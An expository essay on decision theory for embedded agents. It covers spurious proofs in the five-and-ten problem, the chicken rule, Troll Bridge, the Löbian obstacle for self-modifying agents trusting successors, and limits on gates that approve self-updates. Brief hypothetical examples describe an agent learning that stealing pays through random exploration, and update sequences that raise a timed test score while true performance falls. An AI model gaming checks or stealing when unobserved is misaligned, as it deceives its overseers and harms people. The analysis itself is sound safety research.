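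The economist who models the person builds this list in stages, which the person doesn't have to think through. A procedure is a plan that begins with an action or a calculation and specifies what to do after each possible result. The first stage contains only the actions, and each later stage adds every procedure that uses the calculations available so far. The economist then adds whatever uncertainty the person has about the new procedures.

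The finite stages do not always include every procedure. One procedure might begin with a calculation from the first stage, continue with one from the second, then one from the third, and so on without limit. Because it uses calculations from every finite stage, it does not appear at any of them. Lipman therefore adds a stage after all the finite ones, then another after that, and continues through the infinite ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers.

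This process ends. The number of different courses a procedure can take has an upper limit, which depends on how many results a calculation can have. Lipman shows that some infinite stage comes so late that the calculations used by any procedure available there have all appeared by some earlier stage. Every procedure available at that stage has therefore also appeared earlier. The list is then complete and includes every way of deciding how to decide.

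The proof works only if there is a limit, which can be infinite, on how many separate aspects of her uncertainty a person can learn about from one calculation. Without a limit, every set of possibilities would have a calculation to test for it, and there are always more sets than possibilities (ten possibilities form 1,024 sets). The person's uncertainty could then never cover all her options, much as an agent's actions could not name all its policies.

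Lipman also assumes that adding options to the model does not change how the person sees the existing ones, and that she chooses whatever seems best to her. The mathematics can be simpler for someone like Nora. Suppose each calculation has finitely many results and concerns only a fixed, finite number of her uncertainties, and her deadline limits the number of steps. Then the finite stages together already give a complete list.

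Lipman's and Mongin's models are compatible because they require different things to settle. Mongin's requires the recommendation to stop changing from one level to the next, which may not happen. Lipman's requires only that the list of options stop growing. He assumes that choosing from the list takes no calculation, because the person always has some impression, possibly mistaken, of which option is best. Nora can put "choose now", "think until Wednesday" and "spend a morning working out how long to think" on one list and pick the one that seems best. The model includes no account of where that impression comes from and no method for constructing the list for a real person.

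The complete list also has a gap that adding options cannot fill. Lipman notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. If Nora wonders whether it is worth thinking until Wednesday, she can spend an hour on that question first. But thinking for an hour and then deciding about Wednesday is a different procedure, and she has to begin it without knowing whether the hour will be worth it.

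## An agent that proves theorems about its own choice

If Nora is certain that she will choose the hospital, she cannot use the usual formula to work out what to expect from the school. A program that chooses by proving theorems can have a worse problem, because it can prove that the better of two options is worse, and so choose the other, without making any mistake in logic.

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its universe as two programs, which in outline are:

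```
agent():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form
        "if agent() = 5 then universe() = x, and
         if agent() = 10 then universe() = y"
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10

universe():
    if agent() = 10:
        return 10
    if agent() = 5:
        return 5
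```

Each program can refer to the other's code by the same method that lets a program print itself. The agent looks for proofs about what the two programs return, using Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. It doesn't run the universe program, because that would start the agent again.

The agent always takes the 5 if it searches for long enough. This is surprising because, in the universe's code, taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10, so one would expect the agent to find no proof with x greater than y and therefore take the 10.

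This happens partly because of what "if" means in formal logic. A statement "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. So if the agent takes the 5, the statement "if agent() = 10 then universe() = 0" is true. The statement "if agent() = 10 then universe() = 1,000,000" is also true, but the agent isn't looking for that one.

### Löb's theorem

The rest of the explanation is a theorem about statements that concern their own provability. Gödel had shown that a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability cannot be proved in PA, if PA is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences equivalent to their own provability. Martin Löb answered three years later that PA proves all of them. His theorem is more general:

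If PA proves "if □P then P", then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "If □P then P" only when it already proves P. This is surprising because everything PA proves about the whole numbers is true, so "If □P then P" is true for every P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is the false statement 0 = 1. "If PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" then means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, that is, that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

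Löb's proof uses the diagonal lemma, which lets a sentence refer to itself. For any property that PA can express, there is a sentence B such that PA proves that B is true exactly when B has that property. B contains a recipe for its own text, much as a program that prints itself does.

The proof also uses three facts about provability, known as Löb's derivability conditions.

1. If PA proves a statement, PA also proves that the statement is provable. A proof is a finite text, and PA can check it by arithmetic.
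2. PA proves that if "if X then Y" and X are both provable, then so is Y. One can join the two proofs and add Y as a last line.
3. PA proves that if X is provable, then it is provable that X is provable. This is the first condition again, but now as a theorem of PA itself.

In the following table, an arrow means "if … then", a double arrow means "exactly when", and PA proves every line.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
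|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → P | The theorem's assumption |
| 2 | B ↔ (□B → P) | Diagonal lemma |
| 3 | □(B → (□B → P)) | Line 2 and condition 1 |
| 4 | □B → □(□B → P) | Line 3 and condition 2 |
| 5 | □B → (□□B → □P) | Line 4 and condition 2 |
| 6 | □B → □□B | Condition 3 |
| 7 | □B → □P | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □B → P | Lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | B | Lines 8 and 2 |
| 10 | □B | Line 9 and condition 1 |
| 11 | P | Lines 8 and 10 |

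The sentence B is equivalent to "if B is provable, then P". Lines 3 to 7 show that if B has a proof, so does P. Line 8 uses the assumption to replace "P is provable" with "P". The result is the right-hand side of line 2, so PA proves B, and P follows.

### Why the agent takes the five

Let P be the statement "if agent() = 5 then universe() = 5, and if agent() = 10 then universe() = 0". Suppose PA proves P. The agent finds the proof, in which x is 5 and y is 0, and returns 5. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true because agent() = 10 is false. So if P is provable, P is true.

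PA can carry out this reasoning from the code of the two programs, so PA proves "if □P then P". By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the 10 because it has proved that taking the 10 yields nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the 10. Each line of the proof is correct, so checking it more carefully would not help. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that checks a proof supplied from outside before acting. A malicious supplier can still make that agent fail by giving it a valid but spurious proof.

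The agent must search long enough to find the proof. If it stops too early, it finds nothing, returns 10 and gets more money than an agent that searched longer. The argument above also has a gap, because □P covers proofs of every length and the agent's search does not. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length can close the gap, as can giving the agent an oracle, an idealised device that always correctly reports whether PA proves a given statement.

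The choice of 10 as the default also matters. The agent can easily prove that 5 pays 5 and 10 pays 10, but its code does nothing with that proof, because x is not greater than y. If the agent instead took the 10 after finding a proof that it paid more, and otherwise took the 5, the same argument would lead it to take the 10.

### Dividing zero by zero

An agent that uses probabilities can end up in Nora's position. If it is certain that it will take the 5, its probability of getting \$10 given that it takes the 10 is zero divided by zero. Standard probability theory makes this hard to avoid, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. A deterministic program's action in a known situation follows logically from its code, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own code is certain of its own action.

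No real agent is completely certain of what it will do, since its hardware might fail. This uncertainty makes the formula usable, but the formula may still give a bad answer. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path, and goes right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path would be worth 10 to a working agent, but a damaged agent goes on to do so much harm that its total is −100. Since the agent goes right only when it is damaged, its expected utility given that it goes right is −100, however rare cosmic rays are, so it keeps going left.

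An observer who sees the agent turn right would be correct to predict −100. But the agent needs to know what would happen if it went right while working properly, and the figure is based only on cases where it goes right while malfunctioning. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't remove the spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

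### Which proof comes first

The original agent treats the two bills differently, since only one of them is the default. An agent that treated them equally would look for a proof of the payoff from taking each bill, and take the one with the higher proven payoff. Its choice would depend on which proofs it found first.

If the agent tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because a genuine proof only requires reading a few lines of the universe's code, while a spurious one requires reasoning about the agent as well. But suppose that before paying the agent for taking the 10, the universe runs a billion-step calculation that doesn't affect the result. A genuine proof of that payoff may have to follow the whole calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it because it depends only on the agent not taking the 10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs don't get much longer as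 the universe becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated universe the shortest proof will be spurious.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out what such an agent does when PA can prove facts about the order of its search. UDT is updateless decision theory, which evaluates an agent's whole policy, not just a single act. His agent has an oracle for PA. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action would yield. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

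If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, then PA proves every statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, it gets u", so the agent records whichever payoff it checks first. If PA does not prove that the agent will not take the action, the agent records the true payoff.

Suppose the agent checks 0 first for the ten-dollar bill and 5 first for the five-dollar bill. If PA proved that the agent would not take the 10, the agent would record 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and so it would not take the 10. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent will not take the 10, and the agent takes the 5.

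With 0, 5 and 10 as the possible payoffs, there are nine ways to choose which payoff to check first for each of the two bills. If ties go to the ten-dollar bill, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the five-dollar bill in only two of them. One is the case just described. In the other, the agent checks 10 first for the five-dollar bill and 0 first for the ten-dollar bill. Whether an order works can also depend on the tie-breaking rule. Checking 0 first for both bills gets the agent \$10 if ties go to the ten-dollar bill, but only \$5 if they go to the five-dollar bill.

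Benson-Tilsen proves that only one strategy guarantees the best result for this kind of agent, whatever the actual score of each action. The agent must start with the highest possible score for every action. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would then give that action the highest possible score.

### The chicken rule

The same idea can be made an explicit part of the agent's program. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives an algorithm that he developed with Vladimir Nesov, for an agent with an oracle for a formal theory such as PA:

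1. If the theory proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that the theory proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". If a formal theory implies that an agent with this rule won't take some action, the agent takes it. The contrary agent also does the opposite of what a source implies about it, but an agent with the chicken rule does so only when the theory rules an action out.

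In the five-and-ten problem, the theory can prove "if agent() = 10 then universe() = 10" from the universe's code. Suppose it also proved the spurious statement "if agent() = 10 then universe() = 0". The universe cannot return both 10 and 0, so the theory would prove that the agent does not take the 10. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take it, and the theory would have proved something false. So if the theory is sound, it does not prove the spurious statement, and the agent takes the 10.

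This argument shows that the agent will not take the 5. The theory cannot prove this, because if it did, the agent would take the 5. The argument assumes that the theory is sound, which the theory cannot prove about itself. Someone who trusts the theory can therefore predict the agent's choice, but the agent cannot, because it reasons within the theory.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that a spurious proof might use something that accompanies the choice. Suppose an agent always imagines a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. Brain scans might allow a proof that it will imagine 5, with no mention of what it will choose. If it chose 10, it would have imagined 10 as well, and from this contradiction one can prove any claim about the payoff of choosing 10.

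This objection doesn't work against an agent with an oracle. If choosing 10 leads to a contradiction, the theory proves that the agent does not choose 10, and the agent learns this from the oracle in the first step. But the objection is serious for a bounded agent, which might find the proof about payoffs without finding the proof that it will not take the action. Before going on to the second step, the agent is supposed to know that no proof of any length rules out any of its actions, and a bounded search cannot establish this.

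Benson-Tilsen has other reservations. The agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the chicken rule if it could rewrite its own program. In one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, taking any action that has probability zero may raise its probability only to an infinitesimal.

### Random exploration

An agent could also find out what it gets for taking the 10 by sometimes taking it. In epsilon-exploration, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε. If ε is 1 in 100 and the agent faces the same choice 10,000 times, it chooses at random about 100 times and takes the 10 in about 50 of those cases, each time seeing that it gets 10.

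For this to work, the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could learn that taking the 10 has a good outcome in exploratory rounds and conclude nothing about other rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

Even unpredictable exploration can mislead the agent, because an action may have different consequences when it is part of the agent's normal behaviour. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it, and she either judges character very well or can read the agent's source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, she may be unable to foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. The agent keeps both the job and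 the goods, and learns that stealing is beneficial. But if it then makes stealing its policy, she will detect this and not hire it.

More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because the agent's records are accurate about unpredictable thefts but contain nothing about what happens to an agent that steals on purpose.

### Troll Bridge

Precautions against spurious proofs can also lead an agent astray. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying on its own side. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

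In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing has higher utility than staying. A commenter on Demski's post summarizes the argument that the agent won't cross. If the agent crosses, it has proved that crossing is a good idea, and so has in effect proved that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up. Because the agent can prove all of this, it doesn't cross.

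Demski objects to what the agent believes about crossing the bridge, not to its refusal to cross. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe. That should leave the agent unsure whether the bridge would blow up, but it is certain that it would. It also reasons as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across a bridge.

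In another version, the agent weighs probabilities and seems to make the wrong decision too. It is certain of everything PA proves, and it follows a probabilistic chicken rule. It crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, and otherwise stays if it assigns staying a probability of zero. If neither probability is zero, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

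Let R be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves R and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of R, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
3. It therefore did not cross because crossing had the higher expected payoff. It crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

PA can follow these steps, so it proves "if □R then R". By Löb's theorem it proves R, and the agent never crosses.

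The size of the loss makes no difference. If the loss were only a millionth of a unit, an agent that thought its logic was probably consistent ought to risk the explosion for a gain of 10. But this agent treats the explosion as certain if it crosses, because it has proved that it will happen.

Random exploration leads to the same difficulty. Demski regards it as a relative of the chicken rule, since both make the agent take actions it would otherwise never take. If the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as an experiment, a similar proof works. Demski reports, without proof, that an agent that gradually learns mathematical facts might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and stop crossing. An agent that learned only from rewards, without reasoning about its own code, could keep crossing if its initial expectation of success was high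 enough.

Demski describes the result as a catch-22. Agents that reason by proof need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule makes a different faulty argument possible. He also considers the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard, and that any agent that reasons logically will be vulnerable to it. An agent's estimate of an action's consequences should be reasonable even in a problem as artificial as this one, where the outcome of crossing depends on whether arithmetic is consistent. Here the estimate is wrong because of how the agent makes it.

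### Self-knowledge or evaluation

Self-knowledge may seem to be at fault in the five-and-ten problem, since the agent goes wrong because it can prove that it will not take the 10. The chicken rule helps by making such proofs impossible. Benson-Tilsen takes his result as some small evidence that agents which know all the logical consequences of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge in this way.

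But an agent can know what it will do and still evaluate its options correctly. Suppose the agent replaces every "agent()" in the universe's code with 5, runs the modified code, and gets 5. It does the same with 10 and gets 10. Having already proved that it will take the 10 would not change either calculation. Benson-Tilsen notes that a similar method, which evaluates each possible policy by what it would earn if put in the agent's place, would give correct evaluations in his model.

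Conversely, the probabilistic agent at the troll's bridge goes wrong without knowing what it will do. If PA proved that the agent would not cross, the agent would give crossing a probability of zero and therefore cross, so PA does not prove this if it is sound. The agent still concludes that crossing would be a disaster. The fault therefore lies in how these agents evaluate actions they will not take. They use "if I take the 10, then I get nothing" to estimate what taking the 10 would bring, although the statement can be true merely because they don't take the 10.

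*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* reaches the same diagnosis and treats the fault as a specific bug that comes from using the logical "if" in place of the "if" in "what would happen if". In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow makes a similar claim about people who know the consequences of their choices in advance. He argues that some of the puzzles about them are problems for theories of what would happen under a supposition, not for causal decision theory, which recommends acts based on what they would bring about.

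Replacing "agent()" with a number fixes the bug only if someone has marked every place where the agent's choice enters the universe. In the security guard's case, the choice enters once when the agent is alone with the goods and again when the interviewer reads its code. If the agent replaces only the first, stealing looks profitable. It has to replace both to see that stealing would lose it the job. The interviewer's judgement may look nothing like a copy of the agent, so the agent would have to work out for itself that the two are connected. Benson-Tilsen studies agents that use the logical "if" because such agents can discover these connections by deduction. In Slepnev's model, the agent has to find the copies of itself in the universe.

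Demski and Garrabrant observe that the answer seems obvious from outside because whoever states the problem has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, with a gap where the agent fits. An embedded agent has to make that division itself. They add that people can choose the \$10 even when they are certain they will. When asked what would happen if they took the \$5, people may say something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind!", but they still see that they would have less money.

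## An agent that must trust a successor using the same reasoning

A program controls the gates of a dam, and its goal, G, is that the reservoir never overflows. It could install a faster version of itself before next year's storms. The new version's actions will depend on weather reports that have not arrived and proofs nobody has found. The old version must therefore judge whether the new one's reasoning is reliable without checking each step.

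Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this decision in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves building agents very like itself, so the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, the agent has a formal theory T, such as PA or ZFC (the set theory usually used as the foundation of mathematics). It takes an action, including building a successor, only if T proves that the action leads to G.

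### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the successor follows the same rule with the same theory, and always finds some action that the rule allows. Let b be any action it might take, such as opening gate 4 halfway at noon. An outsider who trusts T can approve the successor with a short argument:

1. The successor takes b only if T proves "if b, then G".
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So if the successor takes b, then G.

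The old version can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. But it can use line 2 only if T proves that line, which means that for every action b, T must prove "if □P then P", where P is the statement "if b, then G". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions where it already proves P.

Some actions, such as shutting every gate in a flood, do not lead to G, and a sound theory cannot prove that they do. T therefore cannot prove line 2 for those actions, even though the successor would never take them. The old version could instead work out what the successor would do after each possible weather report. With a thousand reports, it would have to do the successor's thinking a thousand times in advance and would gain nothing by handing over the work.

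Adding line 2 to T as an axiom is worse. The enlarged theory would prove "if □P then P" about its own proofs, so by Löb's theorem it would prove P for every action, including that shutting every gate in a flood keeps the reservoir from overflowing.

The same problem arises even if the agent never changes its code. It will still act on T's proofs tomorrow, and today it has to show that this will turn out well. The agent doesn't have to show this if its designer builds in the assumption that it will always choose well later, as Hutter did with AIXI. But an embedded agent has to reason about its later self as it would about any other part of the world.

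### The future self as part of the environment

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model of this kind in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). At each time t the agent is a policy, πₜ. The environment assigns a probability to each possible next policy, given all the previous ones, so it can alter or replace the agent at any step. The designer looks for the starting policy that fits on the first machine and has the highest expected total utility, with later utility counting for less.

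*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) simplifies this model to one observation and one action at a time, where an action includes any changes the agent makes to its own code. The agent has a fallback policy, a suggester and a verifier. At the dam, the fallback might be to hold the gates at a fixed, cautious setting. The suggester, which is capable but not fully trusted, proposes an action together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the action if the verifier finds the proof valid, and otherwise uses the fallback. As long as T is sound, a bad suggester can waste time but cannot lower the agent's expected utility below the fallback's.

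To justify a rewrite, the suggester needs a proof with three parts:

1. The expected utility of rewriting is the average, over the possible next observations, of the utility of what the new version would do. (One term covers the chance that something breaks the agent, so that it no longer turns observations into actions.)
2. If the new version used only its own fallback, this average would still be at least as high as the utility of the present fallback.
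3. After every observation, the new version does at least as well as its own fallback.

Parts 1 and 2 are about the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves them. Part 3 requires T to prove that whenever T proves an action is at least as good as the new fallback, it really is. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make that fallback the worst policy.

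Fallenstein and Soares also describe what an agent might do if it could trust itself in this way. Suppose its only goal is that someone presses a certain button at some point. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that its goal will be met either way, so it does nothing. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

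They call this the procrastination paradox, and point out that the informal argument depends only on enough trust in one's later reasoning, not on the details of formal proof. An agent that uses ordinary ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button at once. The Löbian obstacle can thus block bad arguments as well as good ones, and anyone who removes it has to make sure the paradox doesn't come back.

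### A ladder of theories

Löb's theorem restricts what a theory can prove about itself, but a theory may prove that a different, weaker theory is sound. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every statement P. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂.

| Agent | Its theory | Successor it can approve |
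|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃ | One that uses T₂ |
| First generation | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| Second generation | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| Third generation | T₀ | None |

Starting at a higher level only delays reaching the bottom. The agent also has to approve its own later self, so it must drop a level with each decision even if it continues unchanged. At one decision a minute, an agent that started at level 1,000 would reach the bottom in less than 17 hours. An agent using a theory that combined all the finite levels could approve a successor at any of them, but it would have to pick one, and the descent would start from that level.

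Each successor also has a weaker theory than its parent, which is odd for a method of self-improvement. The successor may be faster and have better sensors, but it can't prove some things that its parent could.

### Trust that does not run out

There are also sequences of theories that go down for ever. Fallenstein (2013) constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent. To see how this is possible, let Tₙ be PA with one extra axiom:

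If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Tₙ can check that the number n does not encode such a proof and conclude that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, every number passes the check and the sequence never ends. But none of these theories can prove that ZFC is consistent, so none can rule out that some enormous number fails the check and the sequence ends there with plain PA, like the ladder. If they could rule this out, the sequence would lead to a contradiction.

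Knowing that the next theory is consistent is enough for some purposes. Suppose a computer could in principle calculate the reservoir's water level at any given time, and Tₙ₊₁ proves that the reservoir will never overflow. If that statement were false, the calculation for some time would refute it. Tₙ₊₁ would also prove the result of that calculation, so it would be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, Tₙ can conclude that the reservoir will never overflow.

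This works only for statements that a finite calculation would refute if they were false. "Someone will press the button eventually" is not one of them, because however long the button goes unpressed, someone might still press it later. The restriction is necessary. Yudkowsky's note *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an infinite sequence proved the next one sound for every statement, all of them would be unsound.

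Fallenstein and Soares adapt the sequence to expected utility. Because later utility counts for less, the utility after a given time can add only a limited, known amount. This lets them restate "the rewrite is at least as good as the fallback" as a series of claims about finite periods, each of which a computer could check. The agent can then justify any number of rewrites if the utilities are computable. But each new theory is still weaker than the last, and whether the agent trusts its successor at the dam depends on a check about set theory that is unrelated to the dam.

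Parametric polymorphism lets the agent and all its successors use the same theory. The theory is PA with a new symbol K, which stands for a whole number that the theory does not specify. For every statement φ(K), it has this axiom:

If K is greater than 0 and this theory proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1).

The agent can therefore rely on its own theorems after reducing K by one. Suppose each version acts for one minute, and acts only if it can prove that the reservoir won't overflow in the next K minutes. The successor will have proved this about the K minutes that begin when it takes over. The old version may conclude from this only that the first K − 1 of those minutes are safe. It can check its own minute directly, so it has proved that all K minutes required by its rule are safe. If K is 0, there is nothing to prove.

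We can show that this is safe by taking the values of K in order. If K is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so every theorem is true for K = 0. If K is 1, they mean only that the theorems are true for K = 0, which we have just shown. The same step covers K = 2, then K = 3, and so on. An outsider can therefore conclude that the reservoir will never overflow, but the agent cannot, because if this argument could be carried out within its theory for all values of K at once, the theory would prove its own consistency. The agent can guarantee safety only for K minutes, and it cannot prove that K is greater than 0. It therefore cannot trust a successor with the button, since it would have no grounds for that trust if K were 0.

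The draft *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, replaces proof with probability. It describes an agent that assigns a probability ℙ(φ) to every statement φ in a language, including statements about those same probabilities. The draft's reflection principle requires that if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then the agent assigns probability 1 to the statement "a < ℙ(φ) < b".

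A probabilistic version of the liar paradox shows how this avoids a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "ℙ(L) is less than ½".

- If ℙ(L) were less than ½, the agent would be certain of that. But that is what L states, so ℙ(L) would be 1.
- If ℙ(L) were more than ½, the agent would be certain of that too, so it would be certain that L was false, and ℙ(L) would be 0.

So ℙ(L) is exactly ½. The agent is certain that ℙ(L) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer limits on either side of ½, but it assigns probability ½ to ℙ(L) being below ½. It knows its own probabilities as precisely as we like, but not exactly, and this small uncertainty allows the sentence to have a consistent probability.

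Christiano and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such probabilities exist, but they do not give a program that could compute them. The principle also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fallenstein and Soares report that an agent based on this system faces the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as agents that rely on proofs do.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a program that improves itself by proving theorems about itself. One part of the machine works on its task while another searches for a proof that rewriting the machine's code now would bring more expected utility than leaving it alone and searching further. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the change, which can replace any of its code, including the searcher.

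Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as a suggester and a verifier, with remaining a Gödel machine as the fallback. If a rewrite would produce another Gödel machine with the same theory, the verifier has to prove that the new machine will accept only good proposals. The verifier cannot prove this because its theory does not prove its own consistency. Limiting the machine to successors with weaker theories would lead back to the ladder, with each successor's theory weaker than the last.

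The fallback causes a stranger difficulty. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, the machine must rule out that carrying on would do just as well. But the machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if its theory were inconsistent, a machine that carried on might accept any proposal, including the best possible one. The current machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite would do better. The argument assumes that the machine can't predict what its suggester will propose. If the suggester were simple enough to predict for the next hour, the machine might be able to rule out accepting the best proposal by luck in that hour.

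### Tests that approve or reject updates

Instead of proving theorems about whole systems, a programmer might test each proposed update. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask what such a test could guarantee. They define a gate as a program that reads the text of the current agent and of a proposed replacement, always stops, and accepts or rejects the replacement. In their basic example, an agent scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and scores 0 otherwise. They prove that no gate accepts every improvement and rejects everything else.

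The proof uses a replacement agent similar to the contrary agent. When the current agent scores 0, the replacement runs the gate on its own text and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so it is an improvement only if the gate rejects it.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem, because once the current agent is fixed, whether a replacement scores higher depends only on what the replacement computes. But their proof adds an explicit example of a replacement that defeats a given gate.

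They also prove a theorem that they claim goes beyond Rice's, although it follows from Rice's theorem. A searcher receives a program that generates proposals and must return an improvement if the program proposes one. No searcher can always succeed, even though this task looks easier than judging every proposal. For any candidate, one can write a generator that proposes the candidate once and then only the current agent. A searcher that always succeeded would return the candidate exactly when it is an improvement, and so would decide the question that Rice's theorem shows to be undecidable.

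Making the gate random does not help. If a gate that tosses coins is right at least two thirds of the time on every pair of programs, a deterministic program can follow every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and give the more likely answer. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to find a replacement that fools it, but such a replacement still exists.

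A time limit removes the impossibility. If a replacement counts as successful only when it outputs 1 within a million steps, and there are at most a hundred proposals, the gate can run each one for up to a million steps and check its output. The contrary replacement can no longer defeat the gate, because it would need more than a million steps to run the gate.

The time limit causes a different problem that doesn't involve self-reference. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that each raise the score on timed tests and lower the true score. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first agent does all ten correctly but too slowly for the timer. The next agent does one task quickly, does eight slowly and gets one wrong. With each further update, the agent does one more task quickly and gets one more wrong. After five updates, it does five tasks quickly and gets the other five wrong.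 Its timed score has risen from 0 to 5, and its true score has fallen from 10 to 5. This result is the more useful addition to Rice's theorem, because it concerns a gate that works exactly as its designer specified. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

A gate could also accept a replacement only if it comes with a proof that it is better. If the proof system is sound, the gate never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it rejects infinitely many good ones. In their example, this is because some current agents score 0 by running forever, and no proof system can establish this for all of them. If the current agent is known to stop with the wrong output, every improvement can be proved with a record of the replacement's run. How many good updates the gate rejects therefore depends on what one already knows about the current agent.

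In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers a fixed self-modification rule that turns each program into its next version, and a safety property that depends on what a program computes. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version has the same safety status as the current one. He describes the result as Rice's theorem applied one level up.

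His conditions allow a rule that turns every program into one that never outputs anything, if silence counts as unsafe. The next version is then always unsafe, so the two versions have the same status exactly when the present one is unsafe. The theorem holds in this case only because no algorithm can decide whether the present version is safe. Anyone who knew that it was safe could predict that the next version would not be. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the next version's safety is always unpredictable when the present version is known to be safe.

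Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, shows that a single fixed program could simulate an agent that rewrites its solver, its tests or its method of rewriting, however often it does so. Rewriting itself therefore cannot let the agent solve the halting problem for programs with access to the same resources. Lu also proves that no general test can determine when a revision process has reached its final answer, even if the answer changes at most once. For example, a process might answer "this program doesn't stop" until it sees the program stop, and then change its answer. A test that could always tell when the answer would no longer change would solve the halting problem. These proofs rely on the halting problem, as Rice's does, but they concern recognising a final answer rather than approving an update. Lu stresses that agents may still become much faster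 and more accurate.

### Evidence instead of proof

People normally rely on things without first proving them sound. Mathematicians trust PA although PA cannot prove its own consistency, and an engineer trusts a calculator that has been right ten thousand times. An agent could do the same. If it is 99.99% confident that T is sound, it can be at least that confident in any statement its successor proves in T. Löb's theorem restricts what T can prove, but the agent can be confident that T is sound without proving it in T.

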